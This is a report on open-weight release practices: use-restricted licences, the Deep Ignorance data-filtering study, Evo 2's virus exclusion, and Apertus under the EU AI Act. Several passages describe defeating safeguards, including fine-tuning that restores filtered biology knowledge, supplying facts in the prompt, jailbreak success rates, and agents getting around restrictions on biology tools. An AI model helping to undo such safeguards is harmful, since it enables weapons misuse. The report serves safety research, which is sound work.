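The claimant would also need a legal theory. Pistilli and colleagues describe two, breach of contract and copyright infringement. German courts and a US federal appeals court have accepted copyright claims over open-source licences, while in France a claimant must choose one theory or the other. But McDuff and colleagues note that how copyright applies to AI systems is uncertain. If copyright does not protect learned weights, only the contract claim remains, and it works poorly against someone who got the file from a forum and never agreed to anything. The licence also calls its copyright permission irrevocable and has no clause that ends it when a user breaks the rules.

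The precedents that Pistilli and colleagues cite for enforcing such licence terms are all disputes over ordinary software, and none tests a ban on a type of use. The promise that licences can make responsible use legally enforceable therefore relies largely on analogy to those disputes.

Before any of this, someone has to notice the breach. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) say the tools for this are severely lacking. Software that scans code can find a licensed model inside a product, but it can't easily detect what the product does with the model. Watermarks, fingerprints and other methods of tracing a picture or a paragraph back to a model might help in time. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues expect academics and small organisations to struggle most, because a large company might have the resources to track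 how people use its model.

To enforce its licence, a volunteer group would need investigators to find the misuse, an expert to show which model produced it, and lawyers in the user's country. BigScience had no budget for any of these. A company with $101 million could at least pay for a lawsuit, so the same licence terms are more useful to a large developer than to a small one.

The 4chan case shows another limit. Those users used leaked weights before the public licence existed, and anonymous people are hard to sue under any licence. The entry concerns the original weights, so it is poor evidence about misuse of the many versions others later built under the licence.

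### Objections and replies

Open-source advocates object to licences that forbid particular uses, because the first of the four freedoms that define free software is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Report from BLOOM working group*, one participant asked why the group was studying BLOOM at all, since its licence made the model proprietary regardless of its training data. ScanCode LicenseDB lists the general version of the licence, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, as "Proprietary Free". According to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper, the Open Source Initiative later wrote its own definition of open-source AI partly in response to the spread of these licences.

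*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post, compares OpenRAIL-M with two hypothetical licences, one weaker and one stronger. The weaker one could aim only to make everyone feel moral enough to publish. The stronger one could clearly require distributors to bind their users to the restrictions, and could also require them to enforce the terms. The general licence tells distributors to make their users comply, but it doesn't require them to check for breaches or act when they find one.

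Defenders of OpenRAIL answer the open-source objection by arguing, as an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute does, that developers worried about misuse previously had almost no option except closing access. This is a good reply when the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, but a weak one when it would have published under ordinary terms.

On enforcement, Pistilli and colleagues argue that licences work mainly as norms. They compare them with the GPL, a software licence that requires people to share their changes. Developers came to understand and respect the GPL's message without reading every clause, and Pistilli and colleagues hope that use restrictions will spread from user to user in the same way. There is some sign of this. Without a court order, the Korean company SK Telecom tells its staff in its *BigScience RAIL Guide* to state the restrictions, apply them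 to derivative models and consult its open-source office before building a service. Such restraint matters because a company like this might otherwise have used BLOOM, with no bad intent, to predict which customers will commit fraud.

The terms can also be used outside court. A hosting platform can cite a breach as grounds for removing a derivative model, and complaining to a platform costs far less than a lawsuit. Removing the public copy doesn't affect private ones, however. In practice, the licence restrains organisations with legal departments and people who could lose a platform account.

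### Use-restricted licences in 2025 and 2026

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits BigScience with pioneering licensing norms for open language models. Use of the licences grew quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted them on Hugging Face in both of their papers:

| Date | RAIL-licensed models | Share of models with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
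| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 (calculated from the share) | 12.1% |

The number of models kept growing while the RAIL share halved. By 2025, 61.5% of licensed models used open-source terms such as Apache or MIT, which don't prohibit particular uses. The 2025 paper also counts any licence with use restrictions as "RAIL", so the real fall may be larger than the table shows.

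Neither the rise nor the fall reliably shows what developers want. Anyone who publishes a modified Stable Diffusion must keep its restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model under these licences in January 2024. Much of the early growth may therefore reflect the popularity of one model. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads at that time, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

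Large developers differ on use restrictions, so a developer's size evidently doesn't determine which kind of licence it chooses. The 2025 paper lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 among the models with use restrictions, and Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi, IBM's Granite and Mistral's models among those without. Many leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 have Apache or MIT licences. Users' familiarity with a licence may matter more than the developer's size, as one developer interviewed for the 2024 paper said that users find it hard to tell one custom licence from another.

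Small developers still show some demand for restrictions. McDuff and colleagues built a free website that assembles a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones, and users generated 308 licences in about fourteen months. Licences for research use only were the most popular. The total is small compared with the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, but the tool had little publicity. It also meets a need, since another interviewee, a researcher and entrepreneur, said the team didn't have the resources to adapt a licence. PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, also favours this approach, preferring very open models whose licence rules out unethical use.

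A website can draft a licence for a small team, but the team still can't see what people do with the model. McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to respond by making the model itself less capable in the areas that worry them, which would limit even people who never read the licence.

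## EleutherAI and Evo 2: leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can limit a model's abilities in a dangerous field by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This method, called training-data filtering, appeals to developers who publish weights because training a model to refuse leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. To get past filtering, someone has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

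Two non-profits left hazardous data out of training in 2025. EleutherAI tested the method on language models, and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, California, used it for Evo 2, a model of DNA.

### EleutherAI's case for publishing

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in early 2022. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI recalled that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on such models' capabilities, limitations and biases.

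EleutherAI explained its reasons for release in *Why release a large language model*, a blog post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy. The group wanted safety research to happen outside large companies. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that a model of that size would not cause one.

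EleutherAI also thought that withholding a model would prevent very little harm. It believed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get GPT-3's results by enlarging a simple design. It named six similar projects at other organisations. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from them. EleutherAI gave no measurements to support either 99% figure. It dismissed commercial APIs as close to security theatre, because they let large companies claim to contribute to safety while giving up almost nothing.

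An argument about norms had persuaded Leahy to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, but the blog post doesn't address it. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he said that falling prices would spread such models whether or not EleutherAI released one, and that EleutherAI could contribute most by giving academics and other users with few resources a model to study.

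EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Its policy was to publish models comparable to existing ones. It judged marginal risk this way, without a formal test.

*Publication decisions for large language models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some reason to think that secrecy can delay other developers. It estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, with a 90% confidence interval of one to six months. Meta would have finished its comparable model, OPT-175B, only two weeks sooner. These are one writer's estimates, but it is plausible that secrecy slows inexperienced groups most. This fits EleutherAI's argument if the most dangerous actors have plenty of money and engineers, but if they are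 more like a group of volunteers, withholding a model delays them longer than EleutherAI assumed.

Under its reasoning, EleutherAI also had no way to publish a model that would add a serious new hazard. By 2025 large laboratories were warning that their hosted models might soon help novices make biological weapons, and open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind the hosted ones. EleutherAI then looked for a way to publish a model's weights without adding such a hazard.

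### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering hazardous data out of training makes a published model harder to adapt for harmful use. EleutherAI did the work with researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models were meant to suppress hazardous knowledge after training, but attackers could undo them within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text).

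The team worked with biology facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. It took them from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that comes with 24,453 scientific documents.

To build the filter, the team used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from those documents. Software then searched every document in the training data for the terms, using a plain text search that runs on ordinary processors. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from other text. The software discarded any document that the classifier scored above a set threshold. A school textbook that mentions pathogens might contain enough of the terms to be sent to the classifier but score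 low enough to be kept.

Because the classifier read so few documents, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. That would cost about $24,000 at the rental rate in the earlier hosting example, $8.25 per processor per hour. A team with the money to train a model of this size from scratch could probably pay for filtering too.

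However, the filtered models in the main experiments used a cruder rule for most of their training. The team removed every document flagged by the word search, without checking it with the classifier, and so discarded 8.42% of the documents. The team applied this rule throughout one model's training, but used the classifier for another model's final phase, which trained on more specialised text. The team preferred to remove too much rather than miss something, so the results show the effect of discarding many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones.

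### What the models lost and what they kept

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. All had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens. This comparison is the experiment's main strength, because few published models have an unfiltered counterpart.

Models can answer some WMDP-Bio questions, which are meant to measure hazardous knowledge, without having that knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should give 25%, but always picking the longest answer would give 46%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which it never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

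On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as the team intended, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside biology, on everyday physical reasoning and on reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

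The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the hazardous collection itself, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. When the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions stayed the same. This matters because many people fine-tune downloaded models for ordinary purposes.

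O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They hope that finding suitable text will be a greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text with truly dangerous detail should be harder to assemble. But they also say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent collecting such text relates to the success of retraining. A better attack might succeed sooner, so their result is the most optimistic estimate of how long the safeguard lasts.

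### Facts in the prompt, and bad behaviour

A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract in the prompt. A model that can search the web could find the missing facts itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model adds little. This is right for simple facts but less convincing when the person needs help understanding the results, and a more capable model would give more of that help.

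Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, and models with both safeguards resisted attacks best overall. But none withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The team also tried teaching models false biology by adding documents that another model had rewritten with errors. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

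Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. In their view, a model doesn't need such precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

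The largest gap in the evidence is that the study did not test whether filtering protects a model strong enough to be dangerous. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and none of the models could compete with other open models of their size. The team also did not train them to hold a conversation.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

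Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. They trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and write new sequences up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome. In February 2025 the team published the weights, the code and the training data, which makes Evo 2 a fully open model.

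Evo 2 was a large project, although the Arc Institute is a non-profit. According to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it worked with Nvidia to train the model for several months on more than 2,000 H100 processors. Evo 2 is therefore better evidence about open release than about release on a small budget.

The team left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The Arc Institute said more broadly in its announcement that the team excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but the paper describes excluding only viruses.

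The first Evo model had the same exclusion. After its publication, outside experts pointed out how people might misuse open models of this kind, and Brixi and colleagues worked with them on the exclusion and on safety tests for Evo 2. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine and a co-author of the paper, also advised the team, as did members of her laboratory.

Brixi and colleagues checked the exclusion in three ways:

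- They measured how well the model predicts the genomes of the excluded viruses, and it did so poorly.
- They compared its ratings of mutated proteins from human viruses with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work, and found no correlation.
- They prompted it to complete proteins from human viruses, and the results were close to random.

The model was evidently still useful in medicine without these viruses in its training data. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was more than 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones.

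These checks cover only the model as the team released it. Brixi and colleagues warned that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Two of the paper's six authors, Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, had also worked on Evo 2. Epoch AI wrote in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that once a developer has shared the weights, further training on relevant data can restore a capability that filtering had removed. The resistance to such training that EleutherAI measured in language models may not extend to a DNA model.

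Because the exclusion is narrow, it also allows some sensitive research. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes scientists who used Evo 2 and other models to design viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Some teams cannot use this safeguard because they study viruses. The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, kept human viruses in their data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they were assessing their own model.

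### How many biology models have any safeguard

Evo 2 is one of the few biology models with any safeguard. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of about 360 models had one. Epoch AI, the research group behind that count, later surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found safeguards in 3.2%.

| Epoch AI's later survey | Share |
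|---|---|
| All models with any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Leading general-purpose language models with a safeguard | 95% |
| All other biology models with a safeguard | 1.4% |
| Models with a documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Models with downloadable weights | 23% |
| Models available only through an API | 3.8% |

Excluding general-purpose language models, 1.4% is about 17 models. Around a third of those, perhaps six in the whole survey, filtered their training data.

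Universities produce most biology models, so these figures mainly describe academic practice, and probably make that practice look somewhat more careless than it is. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of its data, and a person checked every safeguard found this way, so the survey is more likely to have missed safeguards than to have included false ones. The survey also covers many tools with no obvious use in making a weapon, and their developers may have had nothing to guard against.

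It would be more useful to know how many of the dangerous tools have safeguards. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review in which the research institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools. They rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing a closer look, while more than half fell into neither group. Putting safeguards on every biology model would therefore waste a lot of effort, but a laboratory needs a way to tell which group its tool belongs to.

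RAND is building a calculator that will let a developer enter a model's features and release plans and get back an estimate of the risk, with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not certify that a model is safe. Even a rough estimate before training would help a university group with no biosecurity expert, because the group could still change the data.

### Restricting access to data and tools

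Hazardous data that one developer leaves out of training is still available to everyone else, including people who want to retrain the filtered model. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. Pannu and her co-authors have proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered from 0 to 4 like the safety levels of biological laboratories. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with Pannu, the restrictions would cover only an estimated 1% of biological data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported in February 2026 that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which would treat the most sensitive data much as hospitals treat health records.

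The framework could suit university laboratories well, because they would not have to work out which sequences are hazardous. Whoever holds the data would already have done so. The drawback is that groups with a good reason to use the restricted 1% would presumably need permission. The framework can also do little about data that is already public.

Another approach is managed access, in which a developer gives a model only to people it has checked. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes rules for an embargo period before a model with dangerous uses becomes widely available. During the embargo, evaluators would estimate both what the model can already do and what it could do after training on additional data. The second estimate would address the main weakness in Evo 2's published checks.

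Managed access is a lot of work for a university. Someone has to check applicants, and a laboratory that keeps the weights private also has to run the model for users, often after the grant has ended and the student who built the model has left. Few groups seem to take this on, since only 3.8% of models are available exclusively through an API.

AI agents may also weaken the approach. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that general-purpose agents could help people get around restrictions on biology tools. It adds that agents can already choose and operate some of these tools, which reduces the expertise a user needs.

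In 2026 most of this was still only recommended, and each laboratory decided for itself whether to publish a model. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) sets out options for governance drawn from an exercise on AI and biology held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In August 2026, RAND published nine more strategies for reducing the risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

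### A choice to make before training

A developer has to filter data before training starts, whereas it can add safeguards such as a licence or a gated download on the day of release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A large laboratory might be able to do that, but a university with a fixed allocation on a public supercomputer probably couldn't.

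Many small developers don't get to decide whether to exclude hazardous data, because they fine-tune existing models whose developers have already chosen most of the training data. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. This makes the decisions of the few groups that train widely used base models more important. ESM-2, a protein model, is the base for 58 others in the survey.

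Filtering is now easier for a small developer that does train from scratch, because EleutherAI has published its filtering code and researchers can apply for the collection of hazardous documents it used to build the filter. But the filter covers only one field, so a team worried about chemistry would need its own experts and labelled examples. EleutherAI itself relied on donated processors, a public computing cluster and staff from the UK AI Security Institute.

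According to Casper and colleagues, filtering also proved ineffective in practice on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language models. They suspect that success depends on details of the method, which developers rarely publish. Model cards often omit how much data developers removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one filter worked and another did not. Casper and O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that it leaves much unresolved. Filters have worked best when they removed a whole scientific field and have done poorly on narrower topics. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. Hazardous text also appears in many languages, and a model may be able to infer missing facts from harmless ones.

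Filtering out hazardous training data is harder in computer security than in biology. A language model can do most tasks without detailed knowledge of virology, but the knowledge needed to break into a program is largely the same as the knowledge needed to protect it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Removing everything about software flaws might make a model less useful to attackers, but it would probably also make the model's code less secure.

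## Apertus: a university model released under the EU AI Act

In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers who place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. One month later, two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) published Apertus, a fully open language model that they had designed with those duties in mind. EleutherAI and BigScience had written their own rules for release, but the Apertus team also had to follow a law, because the Act covers developers based outside the EU.

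### What the universities published

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, released Apertus on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, as Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that supports the project, noted in its announcement. According to the technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team also published its training code, intermediate versions of the weights, its test software and the scripts that rebuild the training data from public web collections.

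The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million processor-hours on Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world. Renting that much time at $8.25 an hour, the rate in the earlier hosting example, would cost about $50 million, though a bulk buyer would pay less. The team paid far less because CSCS granted it the computing time.

Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich led the project. Jaggi also sits on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus. The technical report presents the release decision as the team's own and doesn't attribute it to a particular person or committee. The team had legal help, which most small developers lack, and its advisers included two people from the Swiss law firm Vischer.

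### Terms of use

The universities added an acceptable use policy to the licence. The first version, from their joint Swiss National AI Institute (2025), requires Apertus users to cover any claims that third parties bring against ETH Zurich and EPFL because of that use, and to take responsibility for any personal data they process. These clauses mainly settle who is liable if something goes wrong, whereas BLOOM's licence tried to stop harmful uses.

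The policy also covers requests to delete personal data, which the universities can't carry out in copies that people have already downloaded. They promised instead to publish a file of hashes that users could run as a filter on the model's output. Hashes are codes that let a program recognise text without storing it. However, the Swiss AI Initiative lists no filter as available yet in its model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, and asks users to keep checking. Even a finished filter would protect people's data only in copies where users had installed it.

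In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which also handles images and audio. This version has a gated download. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, people must log in to Hugging Face, accept the licence and the use policy, and share their email address and username with the developers. That gives the universities a list of who took the weights from the official page. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, while the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

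The universities also learn how some people use the model. Proton, a Swiss company, offers Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, and users who opt in share anonymised chats with the researchers, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

### How the team chose its training data

The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets copyright owners opt out of data mining. Website owners often do this in robots.txt, a small file that tells automated crawlers which pages they may visit. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in place when the page was crawled. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead looked up the January 2025 files of up to two million large websites and applied them to pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text.

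The Apertus developers dropped a site's text if the site blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers. By their count, about 82% of the English documents they removed came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, but only 6% came from sites that blocked the crawler of the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. A little-known developer that obeyed only the blocks naming its own crawler could therefore have kept most of this text.

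The opt-out method still has gaps. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission to use a site's text. The site's owner, not the text's author, controls that file, so a pirated novel on a permissive site would get through the filter. The team also did not apply opt-outs made after January 2025.

The team used a method called Goldfish loss to stop the model from reciting its training text. During training, the model gets no feedback on about one token in 50. A formula selects these tokens based on the words just before them, so the same tokens are skipped each time a passage recurs. The team planted passages from public-domain books in the training data up to 128 times, and on average the model recalled them no better than passages it had never seen. It closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Many copies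 of these works are online with different line breaks, which change the tokens the formula selects, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. It could presumably memorize a widely pirated bestseller in the same way.

The team replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers to protect privacy, but left in names and home addresses, which have no fixed format. For nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data, it also removed the 5% of web documents in each language that its classifiers rated most toxic. None of these filters targeted knowledge useful for weapons, unlike the filters for EleutherAI's models and Evo 2.

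Respecting dataset licences made the model worse. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained an unfinished 8-billion-weight version to follow instructions, removing datasets with unsuitable licences lowered its average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417 and halved its score on one version of a general-knowledge test. They accepted the lower scores for the sake of responsible development, but a competitor that ignores the licences gets a better model from the same computing power.

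### Tests before release

The team ran several public safety tests. One of them, HarmBench, measures how often a model helps with harmful acts, from harassment to biological weapons. The larger Apertus model gave harmful answers to 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of those with a simple jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around refusals. Its overall rate was 31.9%, compared with 38.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 10.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

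The Apertus team did not aim to make the model resistant to jailbreaks. It reasoned that anyone with the weights can train refusals away, so whoever deploys the model has to add filters. This holds for determined attackers, but it leaves the filtering to every town hall or newsroom that runs its own copy, and many of those have even fewer specialists than a university.

Since refusals offer so little protection, the team tested the jailbroken model for weapons knowledge. It returned fragments of instructions with some worrying ingredients, but nothing more useful than what people could quickly find elsewhere. The team also gave it procedures that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what those procedures would produce. The model gave generic safety warnings and did not identify their use for weapons, which the team took as a sign that it lacked the relevant expertise.

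Apertus did less well on medical misinformation. It usually declined to confirm false beliefs about health, but less reliably in languages with little training data. The team released it anyway because it did much better than other open-weight models. That is a judgement of marginal risk, and a fairly lenient one, since the standard is lower when other models are weak. Like the published checks on Evo 2, these tests didn't cover what the model could do after further training.

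The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, takes a similar approach with its OLMo models without a law requiring it, publishing weights, code and intermediate versions under a permissive licence. It goes further on data, since people can download its training text directly instead of rebuilding it with scripts, and it has let people download OLMo without accepting terms or sharing contact details. It is less strict about licences than the Apertus team, which filtered the institute's instruction data in its experiment, so the fall in scores gives some idea of the stricter rule's effect on performance. On HarmBench, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 gave harmful answers in 22.5% of cases, fewer than the larger Apertus, though the two were nearly equal on direct requests.

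### What the AI Act requires

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the European Commission adopted guidelines on them, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Both sizes of Apertus count as general-purpose under the Commission's criteria, which cover models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

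Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set out developers' duties. Open-source developers are exempt from some of them unless their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Open-source developer | Developer of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Excused | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
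| An EU representative, if based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to use a free and open-source licence, publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, and not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Making money includes offering a free licence but charging commercial users, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It also includes collecting personal data in return for access, unless the developer collects the data strictly for security and without commercial gain.

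The second example could matter for Apertus 1.5, whose download page collects email addresses. The universities sell nothing, so this would be hard to call monetisation, but they would be safest using the addresses only for security. Any developer with a gated download has the same problem. Asking who wants the weights is one of the few checks a developer can make before a download, and the guidelines make it legally risky to use the answers for anything other than security.

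Losing the exemption would create less work for the Apertus team than for most developers. The team has already published most of what the technical documentation would contain, and its model card has a section for AI Act documentation. The main new burden might be finding a representative in the EU. The exemption saves more work for a company that publishes its weights but keeps its methods private.

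The Commission also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Act requires the code's reporting duties to reflect developers' size, and the code's safety chapter lets small and medium-sized companies ask the EU's AI Office for support with some measures. Under the EU's usual definition, such a company has fewer than 250 employees. ETH Zurich and EPFL employ thousands of people, so these terms would not help them, even if the team that tests the model is small.

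### Below the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. (California and New York have set a similar line ten times higher.) Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. The model uses two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weight. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

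6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed count and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two-thirds of the threshold. The team could therefore release Apertus without having to meet the duties in the last row of the table.

Regulators have good reasons to use computing power as a measure of danger. They can estimate it before a model exists, developers can't easily dispute it, and general abilities tend to increase with it. But Apertus reached two-thirds of the Act's computing threshold and was still weak. Some early users called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo, and Schlag says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it doesn't compete with private companies' leading models. The team's experiment with licences shows one reason for the mismatch, which is that different data can greatly change a model's abilities even when the amount of computing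 stays the same.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. That is well below the threshold, and because Evo 2 generates DNA instead of language, the guidelines don't count it as a general-purpose model. For general-purpose models, the Act partly remedies the threshold's errors by letting the Commission designate a model below it as a systemic risk and letting the developer of a model above it argue that the model is safe. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which language models to examine first, but a poor way to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

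Training compute is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. The Apertus team looks like a large company if judged by its training run, but it borrowed the supercomputer, and a grant of processor time doesn't pay for biosecurity experts or for staff to handle incidents years later. Google has both, yet it could release a model with 27 billion weights, the size of its largest Gemma 3, and stay below the threshold unless it trained on more than about 62 trillion tokens. A rule meant to spare developers without money would also need to be based on revenue or staff.

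### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who retrains Apertus becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the larger Apertus model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or further training on some 5 trillion tokens. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate government documents. If it used 100 million tokens, it would have reached about one fifty-thousandth of that threshold.

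WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if the computing power used to train the original model is unknown, the limit falls to a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models. A company retraining a 70-billion-weight model would then reach it after only 80 billion tokens. By publishing its figure, the Apertus team let people who build on the model use nearly 70 times as much computing power before reaching the limit.

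A new provider has to document only its own changes, unless the model poses a systemic risk. In that case, the provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

This rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. Someone could make a model much more harmful with far less computation than the limit, which is a third of the amount used in the original training. EleutherAI's attempt to restore hazardous knowledge to its filtered models took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/600 of the limit for those models.

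### Enforcement and the next version

The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start fining developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By late 2026, it was still unclear how strictly the Commission would interpret the open-source exemption for a public developer. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

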